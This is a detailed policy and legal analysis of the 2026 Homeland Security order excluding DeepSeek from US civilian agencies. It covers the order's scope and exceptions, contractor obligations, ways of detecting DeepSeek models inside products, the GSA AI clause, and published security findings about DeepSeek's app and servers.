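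According to the three agencies, DeepSeek used the answers to train R1 and V3 in areas such as reasoning, legal work and writing. They called the $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of this data.

The dates in the DeepSeek part of the advisory are not quite consistent. The agencies say the distillation for R1 and V3 took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither could have been used to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models, or updates sold under the old names. Other models on the list, such as GPT-4o, are old enough to have been used to train the original R1.

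The agencies wrote only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that knowing about the campaigns is not the same as directing them. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation the next day. Its spokesperson said the accusation had "neither a factual nor a legal basis" and that distillation was a neutral method used throughout the industry, including by American companies that distill Chinese models. The spokesperson also accused American AI companies of imposing unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the spokesperson said China was willing to discuss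 AI with Washington but would take countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress in AI to "technological self-reliance".

The ministry had used a similar defense during the summer, after Americans accused Moonshot of distilling their models to build Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* noted that the ministry denied any distillation by Chinese companies while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. The charge of double standards also has a weakness, because DeepSeek released R1 under a license that expressly allows distillation, so American companies have permission to distill it. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, restrict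 the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. The ministry's complaint about unfair terms is the more relevant argument, because the American case depends heavily on those terms.

The advisory did not restrict anyone's use of DeepSeek. The three agencies advised American AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. As Bot Mutiny noted, the Homeland Security order does not cite the advisory, which came out 46 days after the order. Distillation is also a poor fit for the order's stated concerns about data and security, because whether a developer broke another company's terms to train a model does not determine whether the model is safe to use.

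### The gap in July 2026

On 23 July 2026, the day before the order, section 1532 barred a software company from using a tool that ran on DeepSeek's API in work for the Pentagon without a waiver. No equivalent law stopped the company from selling the same tool, such as a contract summarizer, to the Treasury. The Treasury's security staff could have refused it, but only if they had found out that it ran on DeepSeek.

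S. 765 would have given civilian agencies a common rule about the app, but it was stuck in committee and did not clearly cover an American company's product built on downloaded weights. FASCSA allowed Homeland Security to set a rule for both purchases and software already in use without waiting for Congress. The department had banned Kaspersky software before Congress extended that ban to the whole government. Congress acted first on DeepSeek, starting with defense and intelligence, and Homeland Security followed with a rule for civilian agencies seven months later.

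## What the Homeland Security order requires

Homeland Security's order for civilian agencies, Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, is about four pages long. The department published it in the Federal Register as an appendix to a notice (document 2026-21447). Secretary Mullin signed the order, and the department's general counsel, James H. Percival II, signed the notice, according to Bot Mutiny. The notice only informed the public, and the agencies' duties began when Mullin issued the order.

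### Who must comply

The order applies to all federal civilian agencies, including Homeland Security itself. CISA keeps a public list of these agencies, usually counted at 102, though the current number is unconfirmed. Bureaus within a department must also comply, so the order applies to the Internal Revenue Service, which is part of the Treasury.

Mullin exempted national security systems and "secure compartmented information systems" (presumably the sensitive compartmented information systems named in FASCSA), neither of which he had power over.

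No public order bars DeepSeek from the State Department's main classified network. Congress's two DeepSeek provisions of December 2025 cover the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and the network belongs to neither. The risk is probably low, because classified networks are cut off from the internet and nobody could use DeepSeek's hosted service from one. Someone would have to bring in a copy of the model's weights and get it past the network's security rules.

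The order names Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. and its affiliates. Under general federal procurement rules, two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same person controls both. By that definition, High-Flyer would count because Liang controls both it and DeepSeek, while a minority investor such as Tencent would not. It is unconfirmed whether Homeland Security uses this definition. Congress named High-Flyer explicitly in the defense act.

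### Buying and removing

The exclusion part of the order bars agencies from buying information technology products and services from DeepSeek or its affiliates. It applies to agencies' approved product lists, which typically show the software that staff can order without a new security review, and to service providers' equipment lists, which show what outside firms use to run agencies' systems. It also applies to e-commerce markets, which would include the General Services Administration's online store.

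The removal part covers products and services that agencies already have, including those from DeepSeek and its affiliates and third-party ones built on "DeepSeek implementations". Both Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) mention third-party products under removal but not under exclusion. On a literal reading, the Treasury could buy an American company's contract summarizer built on DeepSeek but would then have to remove it at once. Homeland Security can hardly have intended that, and a cautious purchasing officer would refuse the product.

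A ban on purchases would not stop a Treasury engineer from downloading DeepSeek's weights, which are free. The Treasury would still have to delete the copy under the removal requirement.

The order is less clear about an official who pastes a contract into DeepSeek's website, because the official has not bought or installed anything. NASA and the Navy addressed this in 2025 by telling their personnel not to use DeepSeek. An agency that wants to be sure of preventing such use still needs a similar internal rule or a block on its network.

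### Removal without a deadline

Agencies must remove the products "immediately after the issuance of the Order, or seek an Exception". Mullin set no deadline for finishing. He evidently expected the work to take some time, because he also gave advice for the period before "full removal of covered articles" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). The most sensible reading is that agencies must start at once and keep going until they are done.

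Until then, Mullin "encouraged" agencies to monitor traffic entering and leaving their networks, keep fuller logs, tighten controls on data leaving the relevant systems and flag unusual activity. These voluntary steps would help an agency find staff using DeepSeek's app, because the traffic would go to DeepSeek's servers. They would help much less in detecting an American company's product that runs on DeepSeek's API, because the agency's logs would show only the American company's address.

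Agencies had trouble blocking DeepSeek's website in 2025. The Pentagon began blocking it late on 28 January, but the next day some staff could still get in while others saw a "Website Blocked" sign, according to The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025). The Transportation Department formally blocked DeepSeek on 30 January and at first struggled to catch all of its web addresses, an official there told FedScoop for *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*.

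Replacing a model inside a working product takes longer. If the Treasury's summarizer runs on DeepSeek, the vendor has to switch to another model and check that the summaries are still accurate, and the Treasury may have to approve the changed product. The order sets no deadline, so it is hard to say when a slow agency has broken it.

Homeland Security's 2017 directive on Kaspersky was more specific than the DeepSeek order. It required agencies to begin removing Kaspersky products within 90 days. On the same schedule, agencies would have had to begin removing DeepSeek by 22 October 2026, two days after the order appeared in the Federal Register.

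### Asking for an exception

An agency that wanted to keep a DeepSeek product could request an exception in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". It had to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to its ability to carry out mission-critical functions, or the national interest. It also had to describe any other steps it would take to reduce the risk. CISA reviews each request and approves or rejects it in writing.

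The order counts the 60 days from its issuance on 24 July, so the window closed on 22 September, 27 days before the public could read the order. Johnson reported that agencies had to apply "60 days in advance", which would be a different rule.

The early closing date matters little for DeepSeek's app, which an agency could find on its own devices in July, but it makes third-party products harder to deal with. If the Treasury's vendor, for example, read the order in October and only then disclosed that its summarizer runs on DeepSeek, the Treasury would already have missed the deadline, even if it had searched its systems carefully in the summer. Homeland Security did not explain in the notice how to count the 60 days. If an agency could count from publication on 20 October, it would have until 19 December. That would be a generous reading, since publication is not the same as issuance, and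 EconoTimes treated the window as closed. Whether CISA would accept a late request is unconfirmed.

It is also unclear what an agency must do while it waits for an answer. The words "or seek an Exception" suggest that it can keep the product until CISA decides. CISA has no stated deadline, so an agency might keep using the product for months. EconoTimes noted that the public documents don't show whether any agency applied.

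Researchers may find Homeland Security's order restrictive because it has no separate exception for research. A civilian laboratory that wants to test DeepSeek's models for security flaws on its own systems has to use the general exception procedure and persuade CISA that the work is important enough. The Senate bill and the defense act both included exceptions for research, as did the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025 to keep DeepSeek and other AI from hostile countries out of federal agencies.

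### Who enforces it

FASCSA obliges agencies to comply, but the order does little to check that they do. According to Bot Mutiny's clause-by-clause account, it does not require agencies to report what they found or confirm that they removed it, and it sets no penalty for delay. Agencies that want an exception will contact CISA, but those that find nothing and those that never look could both stay silent. The department also did not estimate what removal would cost.

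Other parts of the government can still press agencies to comply. Inspectors general review each agency's information security every year and could ask for evidence that the agency carried out the order. The Office of Management and Budget influences agencies' technology budgets. Homeland Security could also issue a binding operational directive with deadlines and reporting, as it did for Kaspersky.

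Contractors face firmer enforcement because the ban becomes part of their contracts. Federal procurement officials issued the necessary clauses almost two years before the Acronis order, according to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*. The original clauses barred contractors from supplying anything covered by a FASCSA order or using it to perform the contract. Contractors had to check SAM.gov for new orders at least every three months and report any banned product within three business days of discovering it.

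The government has since reorganized these rules. Homeland Security's procurement guidance, *DHS RFO Deviation Part 40*, puts the ban on violating a FASCSA order in section 40.202(e) of the federal procurement regulations and calls the requirements for carrying out such orders "streamlined". A contractor that violates an order can lose its contract. If it knowingly and falsely assures the government that its product contains nothing banned, it may also face a fraud claim under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

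The Treasury's software vendor therefore has more to lose than the Treasury. The vendor is also more likely to know which model its product uses, so required reports from vendors may uncover more DeepSeek software than the agencies' own searches.

### The date and the delay

The order's "Original Release Date" is 24 July. The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) gives the same date for the signed text. But Johnson described it as a letter in which Mullin ordered the exclusion on 26 June. Both dates could be right if Mullin signed the order in June and the department sent it out four weeks later, but the department has not explained the difference.

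The order's exact date affects several deadlines. If Mullin issued it on 26 June, the window for exceptions closed on 25 August instead of 22 September. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would also have had to notify DeepSeek by 27 May to give it the full 30 days to respond. The July date is safer to use because it is the release date printed on the order.

Homeland Security filed the notice for public inspection on 19 October, 87 days after the July date, and has not publicly explained the wait.

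Diplomacy is one possible reason. In June 2026 Reuters reported (via the Miami Herald) that Washington had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's export blacklist, although an interagency committee had approved the additions the year before. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Letting agencies carry out the order quietly in July and waiting to publish it until after Xi's visit to Washington in late September would both be consistent with that policy.

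The timing also counts against this explanation. Publishing in October put the dispute in the news about four weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi again, at a summit in Shenzhen in mid-November. An administration concerned mainly with avoiding friction could have waited another month.

The delay in publishing may have a more ordinary explanation. The window for exceptions closed on 22 September, and if the department notified DeepSeek on 24 July, the company's time to go to court ran out the same day. Officials may have wanted both periods to end before they published. They may also have wanted agencies to find and remove the software before outsiders learned that it might be on government systems. The similar wait over the Acronis order makes a routine delay more plausible. No direct evidence supports any of these explanations.

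### DeepSeek in civilian agencies before the order

The limited public evidence suggests that civilian staff rarely used DeepSeek's own service. The best account is from June 2025, when the Agriculture Department told FedScoop that it had recorded one attempt to open DeepSeek since January, which its security software had stopped. The department had blocked the site on 28 January, along with other public AI sites that Microsoft, the software's maker, rated as risky. It did not disclose whether anyone had used DeepSeek in the eight days between R1's release and the block.

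When DeepSeek first became popular, staff connected with the White House's Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, which oversees technology policy across the agencies, also asked several agencies whether anyone was using it. A former White House AI official told FedScoop that nothing significant came of this. But the review was very informal, and another source had received no inquiry from the office. It is weak evidence that nobody was using DeepSeek, particularly since Pentagon staff had used it before it was blocked on their network.

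Several agencies had restricted DeepSeek with less publicity than NASA. The Energy Department blocked it immediately, a former department official told FedScoop. In March 2025 the department's chief information officer also barred staff from using DeepSeek on department equipment or on personal devices that connect to its networks. Staff had to report violations to their local security chief. A former Treasury official saw no need for a specific ban because the department's existing controls on technology suppliers would have kept DeepSeek out.

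The Energy Department allowed conditional exceptions for AI research at its national laboratories. If a laboratory was still using DeepSeek under such an exception in July 2026, the department would have needed CISA's approval to continue, unless the use was on a national security system. It is unconfirmed whether any laboratory needed this approval.

A former government official told FedScoop that a formal ban might have some benefit, but that agencies had already restricted DeepSeek and any remaining use might be justified. The former official thought Congress would do more good by giving federal staff better AI tools, so that they had no reason to turn to "worse Chinese models". Later, in August 2025, the General Services Administration arranged for agencies to get OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for a dollar or less per agency.

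All of this evidence predates the order by more than a year, and most of it concerns attempts to reach DeepSeek's own service. The Agriculture Department's software could count visits to DeepSeek's website, but it could not show whether an American product the department had approved was running a DeepSeek model on the vendor's servers. There is no public count of such products in civilian agencies, and an agency compiling one would first have to decide what a "DeepSeek implementation" is.

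## Which products built on DeepSeek the order reaches

Homeland Security's order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but the department has not defined the phrase. As of early December 2026, there is no known public guidance on it from Homeland Security, CISA or the Office of Management and Budget. Each agency has to decide for itself what to remove, and two agencies could decide differently about the same product.

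### Two readings of the phrase

On a narrow reading, the order covers a product if it relies on a DeepSeek model or service when someone uses it. The Treasury would have to remove its contract summarizer if a DeepSeek model generated the summaries. On a broad reading, the order also covers a product if its maker used DeepSeek's technology at some stage, even if nothing from DeepSeek remains in the finished product.

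The words "developed using" favor the broad reading, because programmers speak of developing an app using an editor that isn't part of the app. Mullin could have used the more exact wording of other federal bans. The procurement rule on Kaspersky covers products that contain components the company developed, and the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment applies where the equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of a system.

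The word "implementations", however, suggests that the order covers working copies of DeepSeek's models but not everything made with their help. In computing, an implementation is a working version of something, as opposed to a design for it. Bot Mutiny paraphrases the order's warning about the collection of personal data as applying to accounts on instances that DeepSeek itself hosts. If the order makes the same distinction, the drafters knew that other companies also host the models, and they may have chosen "implementations" to include those copies. They could have written "developed using DeepSeek" if they had wanted to cover everything DeepSeek had helped to make.

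The duty to remove products also makes more sense on the narrow reading. An agency can uninstall a tool that runs on DeepSeek or get the vendor to switch models. But if the order also covered a product because a programmer had asked DeepSeek for help with a few lines of its code in 2025, the agency would have nothing to switch off and would have to throw out the whole product.

FASCSA gives some support to both sides. Congress let orders under the law cover software and services with "embedded or incidental" information technology, so Homeland Security can ban a model even when it is several layers deep in another company's product. But the law is about supply chain risk, such as sabotage or data theft, and the department would struggle to show much of that risk in a product that contains nothing from DeepSeek. The D.C. Circuit's Anthropic decision helps the department a little because it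 was based on what Law360 called a broad reading of FASCSA, but the court was deciding what kind of conduct creates a risk, not how far an order extends into other companies' products.

The risks Homeland Security listed fit the narrow reading better. One is that DeepSeek could send sensitive data in prompts to China "if used by U.S. government employees or vendors", which applies to the hosted service. Another is that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which would apply equally to a copy running in Virginia. Neither risk extends easily to ordinary software whose author once consulted DeepSeek.

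Early press accounts read the clause narrowly, apparently without noticing that it could be read more broadly. Bot Mutiny quoted "developed using" and then paraphrased it as "built on", while The Korea Times summarized the clause as covering third-party products "using DeepSeek implementations". These accounts are weak evidence of what the department meant, but they suggest how an ordinary reader understands the words.

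The order could be read even more broadly, to cover models that use DeepSeek's published designs and software that contains its code. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, has an architecture very close to that of DeepSeek's V3, so someone could call it an implementation of DeepSeek's design, although Moonshot trained its own weights. DeepSeek has also released code libraries that make models run faster on Nvidia chips, and vLLM, a free program for running models, uses some of them. An agency running Meta's Llama through vLLM may therefore have DeepSeek's code on its server. That code is arguably one of DeepSeek's own products, which the order bans directly. Homeland Security is very unlikely to have wanted agencies to give up vLLM, but the order has no exception for open-source code.

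On balance, the narrow reading is more convincing because under it the word "implementations" is not redundant and agencies can finish what the order requires of them. A cautious vendor with a large federal business may still act as if the broad reading were correct.

### Six products tested against the order

| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that calls DeepSeek's own API | Covered | Covered | Clear |
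| A tool that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud | Covered | Covered | Inference, but a strong one |
| A coding assistant that offers DeepSeek among several models | Covered while agency staff can select DeepSeek | Covered | Inference |
| Another company's model, trained on DeepSeek's outputs | Not covered | Covered | Inference |
| A product whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code | Not covered | Covered | Inference |
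| A vendor that uses DeepSeek only in its own back office | Not covered | Not covered | Clear for the order; contract terms may differ |

The order most clearly reaches tools that call DeepSeek's API, but it also reaches a summarizer that uses DeepSeek only to read scanned pages. The vendor would have to replace only the text recognition, but the Treasury could not keep the product without an exception until the vendor did so.

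Homeland Security did not exempt products that run DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud, and its warning about malware in the models applies to them. A vendor would argue that the contract is carried out entirely within the United States, which would have been a good reason for an exemption. The vendor might also argue that its rented server is not an agency system, but this would usually fail because federal information security law covers systems that a contractor operates on an agency's behalf. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuned models such as Perplexity's version of R1.

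A coding assistant whose menu offers Claude, GPT and DeepSeek is a harder case. On the narrow reading, the vendor can keep supplying it to government customers if it removes DeepSeek from their menu. The vendor would also have to check that the software never sends requests to DeepSeek automatically, because some assistants choose a model by price or task difficulty. The broad reading, under which merely offering DeepSeek brings a whole service under the ban, would have the strange result that agencies had to stop using Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud AI services. Both have offered DeepSeek's models alongside many others since early 2025.

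Whether the order covers a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs depends partly on who published the model. DeepSeek itself released the Llama and Qwen models that it distilled from R1, so they are DeepSeek products and the order covers them even without the third-party clause. If an American company trains its own model on R1's answers, only the third-party clause could apply. The broad reading has some merit here, because a model trained this way can pick up R1's slants along with its skills. But people have been posting DeepSeek's answers online since early 2025, and any developer that trains on recent web text has almost certainly included some. Without a threshold for how much DeepSeek output counts, the broad reading would cover a large share of new models.

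The phrase "developed using" best describes code that DeepSeek helped to write, but it is also hardest to apply to such code. Code from an AI model carries no mark of its origin, and a typical commercial product includes open-source packages by many people whom the vendor has never met. If the Treasury hires a company to write a new system, however, and the company's programmers use DeepSeek to do it, the company is using DeepSeek to carry out a federal contract. The standard contract clause forbids this, whichever reading of the order is right. The programmers might also paste the Treasury's own code into DeepSeek's app, which is the kind of leak by "vendors" that the order warns about.

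The order does not apply to a vendor that uses DeepSeek to draft its job advertisements, because doing so puts nothing on an agency's systems. The contract clause doesn't apply either, as long as the work is unrelated to the contract. It would probably apply if the vendor used DeepSeek to check the invoices it sends to the Treasury. Congress was stricter about Huawei: since August 2020, agencies have generally been unable to contract with a company that uses the banned equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to its government work.

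Contractors faced similar uncertainty over Anthropic's models earlier in 2026. Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?* described contractors scrambling to find out whether they could use Anthropic's tools, do business involving them, or deliver them to an agency. These were separate questions because a law can forbid delivery but still allow private use.

### What contractors must do

Homeland Security addressed its order to agencies, but agencies pass the ban on to companies through their contracts. In March, when contractors were worried about Claude, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described an order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) as the government's broadest tool for restricting what contractors could use.

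The original contract clause is 52.204-30 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rules. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explained that the clause covers both specific banned products and everything a banned supplier produces or provides. For contracts outside the Defense Department, the clause applies Homeland Security's orders.

The recent rewrite of the FAR moved these rules to Part 40 and merged the FASCSA clause with the bans on Kaspersky, TikTok, Huawei and others into a single clause, 52.240-91. Agencies adopted the rewrite through "class deviations", which let them depart from the published regulation before formal rulemaking is complete. Both versions are therefore likely to be in force in late 2026, with the merged clause in newer contracts and the original in unamended older ones. The merged clause may not keep every deadline in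 the original, so a contractor needs to read the version in its own contract. The steps below follow the original.

#### Looking for the order

If the company behind the Treasury's summarizer signed its contract in 2025 and last checked SAM.gov on 18 October 2026, the day before the DeepSeek order became public, it would not have to check again until 18 January 2027, because it must check only every three months.

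It is unconfirmed whether the DeepSeek order is on SAM.gov, where the Acronis order appeared in 2025. If it isn't, the company could search the site properly and still miss the order. That search would be a poor excuse, because publication in the Federal Register legally counts as notice to anyone a document affects. Agencies can also name an order directly when they invite bids, whether or not it is on SAM.gov.

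#### Searching its own products

Once the company knows of an order that could affect its supply chain, it must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking for information it already has about banned products. It does not have to commission an audit.

A company that built the summarizer will know which model it chose, but one that licensed it from another firm may have no record of the model and could honestly complete its inquiry without learning that the product runs on DeepSeek. After the Acronis order, Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) advised contractors to assess their supply chains for banned products. For AI, that would mean asking suppliers which models they use.

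#### Reporting and passing the duty down

If the company finds DeepSeek, it has three business days to report the contract, the product and the supplier to the government, along with any readily available information about reducing the risk. Within another ten business days, it must explain what it had done to keep banned products out and what more it will do.

The company must also put the clause into its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial software. Subcontractors do not have to search SAM.gov every three months, but they must report banned products they find. The firm that chose the model may be several contracts away from the Treasury, so the report might have to pass through other companies first.

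Under the original clause, a ban issued during a contract, unlike one already in place, binds the contractor only after the government amends the contract. The reporting duty applies without an amendment, so the summarizer's maker might have to report DeepSeek while its contract still allowed it. The Treasury must itself remove the product, so it would have a strong reason to amend the contract quickly.

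#### Asking for a waiver

A contractor can ask the agency to seek a waiver. The agency may agree, or it may find another supplier. The agency's deadline to ask CISA for a DeepSeek exception has probably passed.

The order's ban on goods and services that DeepSeek "produced or provided" plainly covers DeepSeek's weights inside an American company's tool, but it does not naturally cover an American company's own model trained on DeepSeek's answers. To enforce a broad reading that includes such models against contractors, the government would have to treat the models themselves as banned products, relying on a phrase it has never explained.

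### Finding DeepSeek inside a product

Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, called third-party implementations a major tracking challenge. An agency can see only the vendor's address in its traffic logs, so it has to ask the vendor which model the product uses or work that out from the product itself.

A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, is an obvious document to ask for, but it can easily miss a model that the program contacts over the internet. It works well for finding a library with a known flaw. DeepSeek's API accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a programmer can use OpenAI's software library and just change the web address to which it sends them. The bill of materials would then list OpenAI's library and might not mention DeepSeek.

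A model inventory would be more useful. For the summarizer, it would record each model's name and version, who runs it and where, and which earlier model it came from. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for bills of materials, now have fields for this information. If the entry were accurate, an agency could quickly settle the cases of the API, the American cloud and the coding assistant. It could settle the case of a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs only if the developer had recorded where the training examples came from. Even a thorough inventory would probably not show which programmer had used DeepSeek to write a function.

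Inventories also go out of date, because a vendor can replace the model behind a product in an afternoon without changing anything the customer sees. Federal agencies already publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, such as summarizing contracts, but these do not reliably name the underlying model.

Testing a product from outside gives only hints about whether it uses a DeepSeek model. Models often misidentify themselves when asked what they are. Soon after its release in December 2024, DeepSeek's own V3 sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT. Evasive answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre would suggest a DeepSeek model, but a summarizer may refuse to discuss anything except contracts, and Perplexity showed that further training can remove the evasions. An expert with access to the weights could compare them with DeepSeek's published ones and often recognize a fine-tuned copy.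 Few agencies get that access to a commercial product, so in most cases they will have to rely on what the vendor tells them.

### The General Services Administration's AI clause

A separate purchasing rule may get vendors to disclose more about their models. The General Services Administration (GSA) wrote an AI contract clause, 552.239-7001, that took effect on 19 October 2026, the same day the DeepSeek order became public. The timing looks like a coincidence, because GSA had been working on the clause since at least March. GSA planned to add it on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of ready-made contracts that other agencies can buy from, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

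The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It covers document tools, so it would cover the Treasury's summarizer if the Treasury bought it through GSA. It generally excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally, which is also the most sensible answer for back-office tools.

GSA's March draft banned foreign AI systems outright, including open-source components, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. In June, GSA instead asked contractors to "maximize" their use of models that met certain conditions. According to Holland & Knight (2026), an American company subject to American law had to develop and run the model, and no foreign government could have the power to compel the release of government data. A company under the influence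 of an adversary government could not have developed the core model. The June draft cited a list of adversaries that includes China, so DeepSeek's models would not have met the conditions even if they ran on an American server. The draft did allow incidental foreign components that added no risk of foreign control.

Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies were still concerned about the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to drop the foreign-based restrictions on open-source components altogether. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". On that principle, a DeepSeek model on an American cloud would be no special concern, because DeepSeek never receives the data. Homeland Security's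 order instead bases its restrictions on who made the model.

The final clause partly adopts Nvidia's position. Contractors have to pass its terms only to subcontractors that handle government data. They also don't have to pass on the terms about foreign origin and control for a "fully open" model, one whose developer has published the training data and code as well as the weights. As Will noted, this exception does not cover models with only their weights published. That excludes DeepSeek's models, because the company does not publish its training data. GSA made the same exception for open-source components, which would seem to include DeepSeek's code libraries, so the clause is less strict on vLLM than the Homeland Security order is when read literally.

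The exact foreign-control test in the final clause is unconfirmed. If GSA kept the June wording, the clause discourages the use of DeepSeek's models without banning them, and only Homeland Security bans them outright for civilian agencies.

The clause could still help agencies find DeepSeek. Contractors must make "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, keep records of the vetting, and collect signed statements from them. They have 72 hours to report a material violation. They must give notice within seven days of a material change that makes a model more biased, less safe or less accurate. Swapping in a DeepSeek model that performed just as well might not count as such a change, so the Treasury would do better to ask for notice of any change of model.

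GSA's clause also covers models that Homeland Security's order does not. A vendor that replaced DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen would satisfy the order, which names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, but Qwen would fail the June draft's conditions for the same reasons as DeepSeek. A model from the French company Mistral would also fail them, if only because its developer is not American.

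## The security reasons given and the evidence for them

Homeland Security justified the ban by listing six risks, most of them about DeepSeek's own service and only one about the models themselves. Some early reports missed the list. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) told readers that the department "did not specify the security threats behind the decision". That is true of the notice at the front of the Federal Register document, which is a short legal announcement. The reasons are in the signed order, printed behind it as an appendix, under the heading "Summary of Risks from Source". ("Source" is FASCSA's word for a supplier.)

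Mullin's six points, as Bot Mutiny set them out, are:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China.
- Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence bodies "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure.
- Anyone who opens an account on a service that DeepSeek hosts gives it personal information, and DeepSeek may also track users and "digitally fingerprint" them.
- Prompts from government staff or vendors may carry sensitive data to China, where it "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs".
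- The models may contain malware or other security flaws.
- DeepSeek's iPhone app has "multiple critical vulnerabilities".

Johnson quoted Mullin as writing that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors", meaning several ways harm could reach an agency's systems. Reports of the phrase vary and its exact wording is unconfirmed, but the wording matters little because Mullin went on to list the threats.

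The footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a report by a House select committee and an analysis of the iPhone app by NowSecure, an American app-testing company. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an AI-written analysis of the text, the app study is the only research cited for the sentence about malware. It is poor support, because the app runs on the user's phone while the model runs on a server, and a badly built app reveals almost nothing about what is in the model.

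The Dispute Index also pointed out that the order covers more than the DeepSeek-hosted services it discusses. Mullin may have had better evidence than he cited, since he also relied on unpublished material from the Federal Acquisition Security Council. The public evidence on DeepSeek comes mostly from 2025, and it is much stronger for some of the six points than for others.

### What the hosted service collects

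DeepSeek's own privacy policy is the best evidence of where its servers are and what personal data it collects. In the version in force when R1 came out, the company told users that it collected their prompts, uploaded files and chat history, along with account details such as email address, phone number and date of birth. It also collected the device's model, operating system, IP address and language setting, and "keystroke patterns or rhythms". It stored all this in China. DeepSeek has since revised the policy, but in July 2026 Mullin still said the servers were in China.

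Fingerprinting a device means combining details like these until they single out one machine. Many people have the same phone, but far fewer have that phone with the same system version, language and network address. A company can then recognize the device even if its owner logs out or opens a new account.

American AI services collect much of the same information, and Johnson noted that some of Mullin's privacy concerns could apply to American models too. The data would still be useful to a foreign intelligence service. If several Treasury officials had used DeepSeek, their email addresses, network addresses and working hours would help a spy write convincing fake emails to them, even if none had uploaded a contract.

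South Korea's privacy regulator reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek had transferred users' data without consent for about a month after its Korean launch in January. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used the company's services to improve security and the app's interface. The regulator found that this did not require sending the prompts, and DeepSeek said it had stopped sending them on 10 April.

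The Korean findings support Mullin's worry about prompts. An official who typed a question into the app in January 2025 could not have known that a second company would receive it. But that company was a commercial contractor, and the regulator did not report that any of the data reached the Chinese government.

### The iPhone app and the open database

NowSecure published its analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app on 6 February 2025, when the app was near the top of Apple's charts. Its researchers examined the app's code and monitored its network traffic, and found that DeepSeek had switched off App Transport Security, an iPhone feature that blocks unencrypted connections, for the whole app. As a result, the app sent some registration and device data unencrypted, and anyone on the same network could read or alter it.

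The app encrypted some data with Triple DES, an old method that US government standards had ruled out for new encryption after 2023. The key was written into the app's code, so every copy had the same one, and anyone who extracted it from one copy could use it to decrypt data from another. NowSecure also found that the app stored usernames, passwords and encryption keys insecurely on the phone.

The flaws NowSecure found are basic mistakes that would have justified keeping the app off government phones whatever country it came from. They would mainly help a stranger on the same hotel Wi-Fi. The Chinese authorities would not need them, because DeepSeek already has the data. An ordinary update could fix them all. NowSecure's analysis was more than 17 months old when Mullin's order came out, and it is unconfirmed whether the current app still has the flaws.

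Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, discovered a worse lapse in January 2025. They mapped the parts of DeepSeek's network that faced the public internet and within minutes found a database that required no password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's internal systems. The researchers could have taken full control of it. They told DeepSeek, which quickly closed off access.

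Nobody knows whether anyone found the database before Wiz did. Wiz's discovery shows that almost anyone could have obtained users' chats, including spies from countries other than China. Wiz found the database in the weeks when DeepSeek, a small research company, suddenly had millions of users, so the discovery is weak evidence about how DeepSeek secures its servers now. Neither Bot Mutiny nor The Stochastic Parrot mentions Wiz among the sources Mullin cited.

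When Governor Youngkin of Virginia banned DeepSeek in February 2025, he cited similar studies that had found unencrypted data, weak resistance to jailbreaks and a failure to block harmful prompts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*.

### Whether Beijing could get the data

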